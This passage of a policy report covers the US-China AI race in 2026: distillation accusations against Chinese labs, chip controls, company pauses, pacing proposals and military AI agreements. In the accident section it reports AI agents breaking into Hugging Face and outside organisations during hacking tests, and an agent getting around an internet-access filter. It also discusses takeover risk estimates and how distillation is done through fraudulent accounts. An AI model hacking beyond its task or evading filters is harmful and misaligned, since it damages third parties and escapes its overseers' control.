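No one could observe the last of these unless Beijing lifted its import limits. The others are also hard to interpret. Chinese models could fall behind because American companies got better at preventing distillation, not because of the chip rules. They could also keep pace because BIS granted many licences or enforced the rental rule poorly. Chinese factories would need years to replace a large amount of lost computing power, so a growing lag in 2027 would show only that the controls work in the short term. Huawei's production of advanced chips and China's progress in lithography are better guides to whether the effect will last.

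## Copied models and published weights: does Chinese progress depend on American research?

Besides using American chips, Chinese laboratories read American papers, hire people who have worked in the United States and train their models on answers from American models. If most of their progress comes from this borrowing, an American slowdown would slow China too, even without an agreement. Otherwise, it would mainly give Chinese laboratories time to catch up.

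### How American research reaches China

Google and OpenAI developed many of the main ideas behind today's language models, including the Transformer, the design that nearly all of them use. Google published the Transformer in 2017, so Chinese companies didn't have to steal it. American companies publish less now, but a competitor learns something from seeing that a method works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI notes that some of these models were trained with several times less compute.

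Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, which probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It guesses that pay is part of the reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. A thief who copied a model's trained parameters would have the whole model, but the American accusations against Chinese laboratories in 2026 were about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

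Open-weight models now spread research in both directions between the United States and China. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. This was legal, whereas using answers from GPT or Claude in the same way is prohibited.

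### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible answer. Today, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people usually mean training on a stronger model's written answers. The process has four steps:

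1. The copier writes a large number of tasks in a field where it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

The copier can also have the teacher model mark the student model's work and use the marks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well.

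DeepSeek showed what a student can gain when it trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, on answers from its own R1. Epoch AI reports the scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
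| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came fairly close to its teacher's performance, but the smallest scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on the science questions.

Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the student must already be a capable model. Its developer first has to train it on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, which takes many chips. Reinforcement learning takes many more, because the student has to make its own attempts even if the teacher marks them. Anthropic therefore expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder too. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, but not tenfold, which is roughly the compute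 disadvantage many Chinese laboratories have.

A model trained on another model's answers also learns little about tasks the other model refuses. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, passes on a suggestion that K3 was worse at hacking than its programming ability implied because it learned from Anthropic's Fable 5, which refuses hacking tasks. Moonshot may also have left hacking out of K3's training, or K3 may be weaker at difficult reasoning.

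### The accusations of February and April

In early 2025 OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models. It published no evidence, as Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, point out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail in February 2026. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude:

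| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, inoffensive replies on political topics |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The company said it had identified the laboratories from IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

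The three cases differ greatly in size. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.2 billion, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. DeepSeek's use of Claude therefore cannot explain much of its progress, though it may have learned more from other American models.

In an April White House memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". He acknowledged that the copies did not fully match the originals but said they cost much less to develop, according to The Signal's *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee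 had approved a bill the day before the memo to list and sanction companies that copy American models.

China's foreign ministry called the claim "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft. China says it's slander*. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models. That may be the motive, but it does not rebut Anthropic's account data.

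### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier. The Miami Herald article *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. The encryption rules of the 1990s similarly affected Americans, because companies gave them the weak products meant for foreigners.

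The Commerce Department did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

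According to Anthropic, officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety rules. The company said the flaws were minor and common to other models, and called the order a misunderstanding in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Fable 5 was public again on 1 July. Anthropic had probably satisfied officials about the jailbreaks by then, but this is a guess, because the department had not said publicly what would end the suspension.

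The order showed that Washington can withdraw a closed model from the whole world in an evening, which it cannot do with an open-weight model. It was not aimed at distillation, and it did not last long enough to show how Chinese laboratories would do without American models.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

On 22 July, about a week after Kimi K3 came out, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Fable 5. He said the company used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. He cited government information but did not publish it.

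Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied sarcastically that his company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", counting from 1 July. Xian left out the few days in June when Fable 5 was first available. Distillation also comes late in training and can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Xian's point does limit how much of Kratsios's claim can be true. Moonshot could not have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in five weeks, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last stage of training.

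Users soon noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this on 17 July. When the researchers asked K3 who it was, with no other instructions, it claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs. None of the six other models they asked claimed a false identity. Three days later, K3 did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 attempts, which suggests that Moonshot had changed its service.

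The researchers then told each model that it was Claude and looked for changes in its behaviour. GLM-5.2's share of uncensored answers on topics sensitive in China rose from 17 to 85 percent, and it used more of Claude's typical phrases. K3's style hardly changed, and it used Claude's most distinctive phrase far less often than Claude does. The researchers concluded that both models had absorbed text about or by Claude, but that this did not prove distillation. The internet contains a lot of Claude's writing, and a model can learn from it without anyone querying Claude.

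In a separate test, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, got K3 to give a dated product name for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Together with Anthropic's account data, these results make it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but they are much weaker evidence that it used Fable 5.

### The argument of "America First"

MTS Live's *America First*, an essay from August 2026, draws a hopeful conclusion from accusations that China advances by copying American models. A laboratory that depends on copying cannot easily pass the one it copies, so if Chinese models follow public American ones, slowing the American models might slow both countries without a treaty. Yet some of the people making the accusations also warn that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. The essay acknowledges that its argument is speculation, based partly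 on social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. It calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

Zvi's view of Chinese strategy supports the essay. He thinks Beijing has deliberately chosen to follow closely and cheaply, and that switching to leading would take a long time and a lot of money even if the United States paused. Epoch AI adds that copying methods and distilling models mainly help a laboratory catch up, and that it could pass the leader only through its own innovations.

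Other writers think Chinese laboratories could manage without distilling American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing American models would be a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most, while ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

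In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert considers Chinese models good enough to serve as teachers, so Chinese laboratories could also learn from one another's models. That would help the weaker companies more than the strongest one, which would have no better Chinese model to learn from.

### Methods that Chinese laboratories developed

DeepSeek has published at least two methods of its own that other laboratories use. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs by compressing the data it stores about earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the computing needed for reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, so the laboratory does not need a second large model to estimate what score to expect.

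Moonshot made larger changes in K3. Much of the model uses a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and corrects it with each new word, instead of storing data on every earlier word. K3 also has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time. Moonshot claims that these changes, together with better data and training, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. The design is new. LMSYS (2026), whose engineers adapted the SGLang software to run K3, found that no existing code for running a model's experts would work with it.

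Moonshot based K3's design partly on other groups' research. K3 combines DeepSeek's latent attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia published in 2024. If an American slowdown left universities free to publish, Chinese laboratories could keep using their research. A ban on publishing would also hurt American laboratories, since they read Chinese papers and use Chinese methods.

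Chinese companies also compete hard with one another. Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 each led a widely used ranking of open-weight models in the first half of 2026. Three days after Kimi K3 appeared, Alibaba showed an early version of Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Training models of this size takes a great deal of compute, even for developers who copy other models.

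Even so, China's lag has stayed fairly steady for years, as one would expect if Chinese laboratories depended on American research. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that the gap in compute has not changed much either.

### When would China overtake a slower United States?

A simple model shows how the answer depends on how much Chinese progress is borrowed. Its unit of ability is one month of American progress at today's speed, so the United States gains 1 a month and China is 7 behind, Epoch AI's average. In the model, Chinese laboratories gain *o* a month from their own work, plus *b* for every month of the gap, since a laboratory that is further behind has more to copy. The gap is steady now, so *o* + 7*b* = 1. If 40 percent of China's speed is its own, *o* is 0.4 and *b* is about 0.086.

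If the United States slows to a speed of *s*, the gap changes by *s* − *o* − *b* × gap each month. If *s* is greater than *o*, the gap shrinks to 7(*s* − *o*)/(1 − *o*) and stays there. If *s* is less than *o*, China overtakes the United States after 7/(1 − *o*) × ln[(1 − *s*)/(*o* − *s*)] months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| China's own share of its speed | US at half speed | US at quarter speed | US stops |
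|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never; gap settles at 3.1 | Never; gap settles at 1.2 | After 18 months |
| 40% | Never; gap settles at 1.2 | After 19 months | After 11 months |
| 70% | After 21 months | After 12 months | After 8 months |

China overtakes the United States only if its own speed is greater than the slowed American speed. In the cases marked "never", Chinese progress eventually slows to the American speed, which is what "America First" aims for, but by then most of the American lead is gone. If the United States stops completely, it always loses its lead eventually, because even a laboratory that copies a great deal makes some progress of its own.

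In the 40 percent case, China needs 11 months to reach today's American level, although the United States was at China's level only 7 months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls the 11 months the forward-looking gap and the 7 months the backward-looking gap. Published estimates of China's lag are usually backward-looking, so they can make China seem closer to taking the lead than it is.

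In the model, China's own speed is fixed, but an American slowdown could raise it. Chinese companies that could no longer copy would have to spend more on their own data and experiments, and Beijing might put in more money if it saw a chance to lead. A shortage of chips would lower China's own speed. Chip controls and a slowdown could therefore work together, as 80,000 Hours suggests, if the controls kept that speed below America's.

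"America First" also points out that American companies could slow their public releases more than their internal research. If they released nothing new but continued internal research at half speed, their real lead in the 40 percent case would shrink from 7 months to a little over 5, then slowly grow again once China had nothing left to copy. This would protect the American lead better than an equal slowdown in both, but it would do less for safety. An unreleased model can still escape its developers' control, and outsiders would have less chance to test it.

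Hacking offers some evidence of how much of China's AI progress is its own. Chinese laboratories have had few American models to learn hacking from, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and public models refuse many hacking tasks. If the laboratories depended mainly on learning from American models, they should have fallen further behind in hacking than in other fields. Yet Epoch AI's October estimate of their lag on cyber tasks is about the same as their average lag in general ability. Either China's own contribution is substantial, or a Chinese model that learns ordinary programming from an American model gains much of its hacking ability in the process.

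## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development at home

In 2026, after accidents, American companies began to slow some of their own AI work while Chinese laboratories carried on. No law required the companies to slow down, and China had promised nothing in return. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked Congress to make every American frontier company slow down.

### What the companies paused

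In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not it had a lead. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and another may build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and the top American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, so it may never have to pause under the new rule.

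The accidents came that summer. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The companies' own statements, the Press Trust of India, Reuters and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describe what they held back afterwards:

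| Month | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training exercises for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, after an agent got around a filter on internet access |
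| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model for at least six weeks, and general releases of new frontier models |

Amodei wanted the November delay to allow time to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned. He said that no accident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

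These pauses had little effect on frontier AI development in the United States as a whole. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow development, but did not ask the United States to do so alone.

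In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He said that AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

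In the first step of his plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check how it trains its models, check the finished products, and report accidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI soon promised the same. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

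Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States during the slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to protect the American lead by restricting chips and chip-making equipment, improving security against model theft, and countering unauthorised distillation.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

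- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
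- Regulators would stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The essay does not say what those levels should be.

The waiting period would limit how often one generation of AI can help build the next. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Training a new generation still takes months, so the 14-day rule has little effect on Anthropic today. A longer wait would matter more if AI cut development time to weeks, but it would not limit how much more capable each generation could be.

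### State laws and the White House accord

The binding American rules of 2026 require much less than the proposals do. Under California's SB 53, in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the largest developers must publish safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models.

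On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Congress may attempt more in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Trump could still veto a bill. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules.

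### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that rules like California's cost too little to affect the race. He guessed that the required tests might cost a company $25 million, about 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for likely future rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

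Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. If the rules raise training costs by 2 percent, as he estimates, the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. With 80,000 Hours' more recent estimate of sixteen to one, it falls to about 15.7. If the rules add 20 percent, ten times his estimate, the sixteen-to-one advantage is still more than thirteen to one. He estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a 2 percent increase in costs would delay American companies by about three to six days.

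Some rules could widen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which should make spying harder. Alexander worries more about laws that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, because he expects China to compete mainly through AI in factories, robots and weapons.

His calculation covers rules that make companies test and disclose. Rules meant to slow companies down have far greater drawbacks. Anthropic's six-week delay may have cost it little money, but Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei considers American laboratories rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the leading American laboratories stopped for six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

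### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out what the government could require in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It recommends starting with simple rules and moving to better ones as regulators gain experience:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none to train new models.
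2. **Minimum shares of compute.** For example, 70 percent would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent to improve capabilities.
3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month.

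The second option shows how much further pacing goes than SB 53. If companies now use half their compute to improve capabilities, a cut to 5 percent would reduce that research compute tenfold. If Chinese companies made no cut, an American advantage of 16 to 1 would shrink to 1.6 to 1 in this kind of research. The project expects the safety research to improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the compute would, so the advantage might be about 3 to 1.

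Companies would also have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research. The project proposes making them publish most of the results and code, so that competitors would gain from any disguised work on capabilities. Publication might also help Chinese laboratories and discourage companies from testing safety methods on their best unpublished systems.

The project prefers the fourth option because it would slow companies most when the danger is greatest. Fixed shares of compute would cause most of their delay early, when models are weaker. But the risk limit depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies will lobby them, and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked. A limit of 1 percent a month is also far looser than American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

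### Can safety research keep up?

A limit on risk helps only if researchers can make powerful models safer before the United States loses its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests this using the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the paper's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of it along the way. The United States could take up to 12 months longer than that without being overtaken.

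Gan caps the combined monthly risk from three companies at about 4.9 percent. Without any safety research, the risk from just running the final model would be about 57 times that limit, and would have to be halved 5.84 times to meet it. If the companies put all their compute into safety, each halving takes about 2.94 months, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

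A workable rule needs somewhat more, because companies must also develop the models. Gan proposes that they spend a year entirely on safety and then follow their original development path a year late. Compute would have quadrupled by then, so the same research would need an eighth of their compute instead of half. If they put all the rest into safety, the plan succeeds at 69 percent of the assumed productivity and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent.

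In that version the companies would serve no customers for 30 months. Gan assumes that their compute keeps growing, although they would have lost the revenue that pays for it. If safety research is as productive as it is in the scenario, a milder version needs only seven and a half months of learning and costs about 4 percent of the value of five years' services. But nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule, and includes the rival only as the deadline.

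### How many months a lead buys

A country working at half its normal speed falls half a month behind its own schedule every month. If it leads by *L* months and works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, a rival that keeps its present pace will catch up in *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

| Lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
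| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and Epoch AI's average is seven. But the project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, because China would have no new American models to copy. This is close to the 11 months that the follower model in the previous section gives if 40 percent of China's speed comes from its own work.

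A government that wanted to keep some of its lead would have less time. If it were seven months ahead and wanted to stay three months ahead, it could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight.

If Washington overestimates the American lead over China, it may not notice until too late. Suppose it believes the lead is 12 months and plans two years of development at half speed, but the lead is actually seven months. China would draw level after 14 months and be five months ahead by the end of the plan. The United States could speed up again, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but only once it knew it was losing. Public tests would not reveal a Chinese model that its developer kept secret, and American companies would need time to move staff and computers back to capability research.

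A shorter lead also leaves less time for safety research. Gan's formulas, with the same limit on risk, give the following results:

| Delay the lead allows | No rule works if safety research is less productive than | Gan's plan works from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 57% of the assumed value | 69% |
| 8 months | 66% | 82% |
| 4 months | 78% | 103% |

With only four months, the plan fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. A government that had planned for 12 months would have to accept more danger or let China overtake it.

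The value of a lead also depends on when a country uses it. In Gan's scenario, AI moves from the midpoint to the top of its range of ability in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the danger. A three-month lead is therefore worth much more then than at the start. This is a good reason to save most of a slowdown for later, if the government can recognise the right time. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should begin now.

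### Racing, or stopping together

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that China would not pause. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, has argued since 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, without European-style regulation.

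Opponents of a slowdown can still accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that the United States would certainly lose time, while the gain in safety depends on research whose value nobody can measure. China could use any lead it gained, and it has promised nothing in return. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. A slowdown might also last longer than planned, since Congress can take years to repeal a law.

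The administration has not consistently protected the American lead in AI. Alexander cites an estimate that letting China buy advanced American chips could reduce the American compute advantage to about two to one, far more than any safety law he considered would reduce it. The US government later allowed such sales. Racing may also fail to preserve the lead, because American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. China might steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States could be further ahead when the lead mattered.

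Eliezer Yudkowsky, who like David Krueger wants any halt to include China, expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, whichever country makes it. If he is right, an American halt that China ignored would only delay the disaster. The AI Futures Project's estimates partly support this view. In its example, domestic pacing lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, which is still a terrible risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with much lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent. Anyone who accepts those figures has more reason to think a moderate slowdown would be enough.

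Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban would be American law, so it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from developing superintelligence.

Amodei considers any pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to stopping alone, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and these reasons would apply to a joint pause too. Zvi finds no good argument for that belief in Amodei's essay.

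### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust the competitors to fix it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company held the sale in November and raised $81.3 billion. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies in a summary of his article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank severely; METR has no such power over Anthropic.

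Amodei accepted much of this in his second essay, which asks for mandatory rules and regulators who can block a model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace. Agreeing that government should decide leaves open who would write the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that large companies can afford regulation that would ruin new ones. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by covering only frontier companies, but a small company would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

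The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. According to Zvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that an employee has, because both want to protect trade secrets. Only a regulator could make the companies grant that access.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with one another.

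### Beijing's reaction

Chinese state media treated Amodei's first essay as an attack on China. Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto also says that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials and newspapers often use such phrases, but it would be unusual for Xi himself to answer a company executive.

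The accusation is exaggerated, since Amodei also proposed cooperation with China. But he did ask Washington to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to chips, so Beijing had reason to think the slowdown was meant to keep China behind.

The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. Alexander thinks that American safety rules could strengthen the people in China who argue for caution. The events of 2026 give little support to either idea, but they were a poor test because China never saw the United States as a whole slow down. The company pauses lasted only weeks, Google kept releasing models, and Washington tightened its chip controls in November.

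## What the United States and its rivals have agreed about AI

No government has promised another that it will slow its AI research. The United States and its rivals have talked about how armies should use AI and how to warn each other of accidents. The few limits they have accepted are not in any treaty. The most detailed American rule on military AI is one the Pentagon wrote for itself.

### Directive 3000.09

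The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." A commander can meet that requirement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so no one has to approve each shot.

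Most of the directive concerns procedure. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them. The armed forces must test them in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to interfere. Weapons that defend a ship or base from incoming missiles while an operator watches can skip the senior review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

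The Pentagon remains free to change these rules, but Congress has told it to report any changes.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

In February 2023 the State Department invited other governments to accept similar principles through a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, train the people who operate it and test it thoroughly. They also promise to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspectors.

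More than fifty governments, most of them American allies or partners, have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China, Russia and India have not. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the final text in November 2023.

The declaration may help allies who fight together trust each other's equipment, but it does not limit the armies that worry American planners. The United States has since become less keen on such statements. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the governments present signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

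### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. The United States, Russia, China and India want different things from the talks:

| Country | Position |
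|---|---|
| United States | Keep working by consensus towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Restrictions or bans are premature |
| China | Open to a new protocol, but has proposed to ban only a narrow class of weapons |
| India | The convention is the right forum, but a binding treaty is premature |

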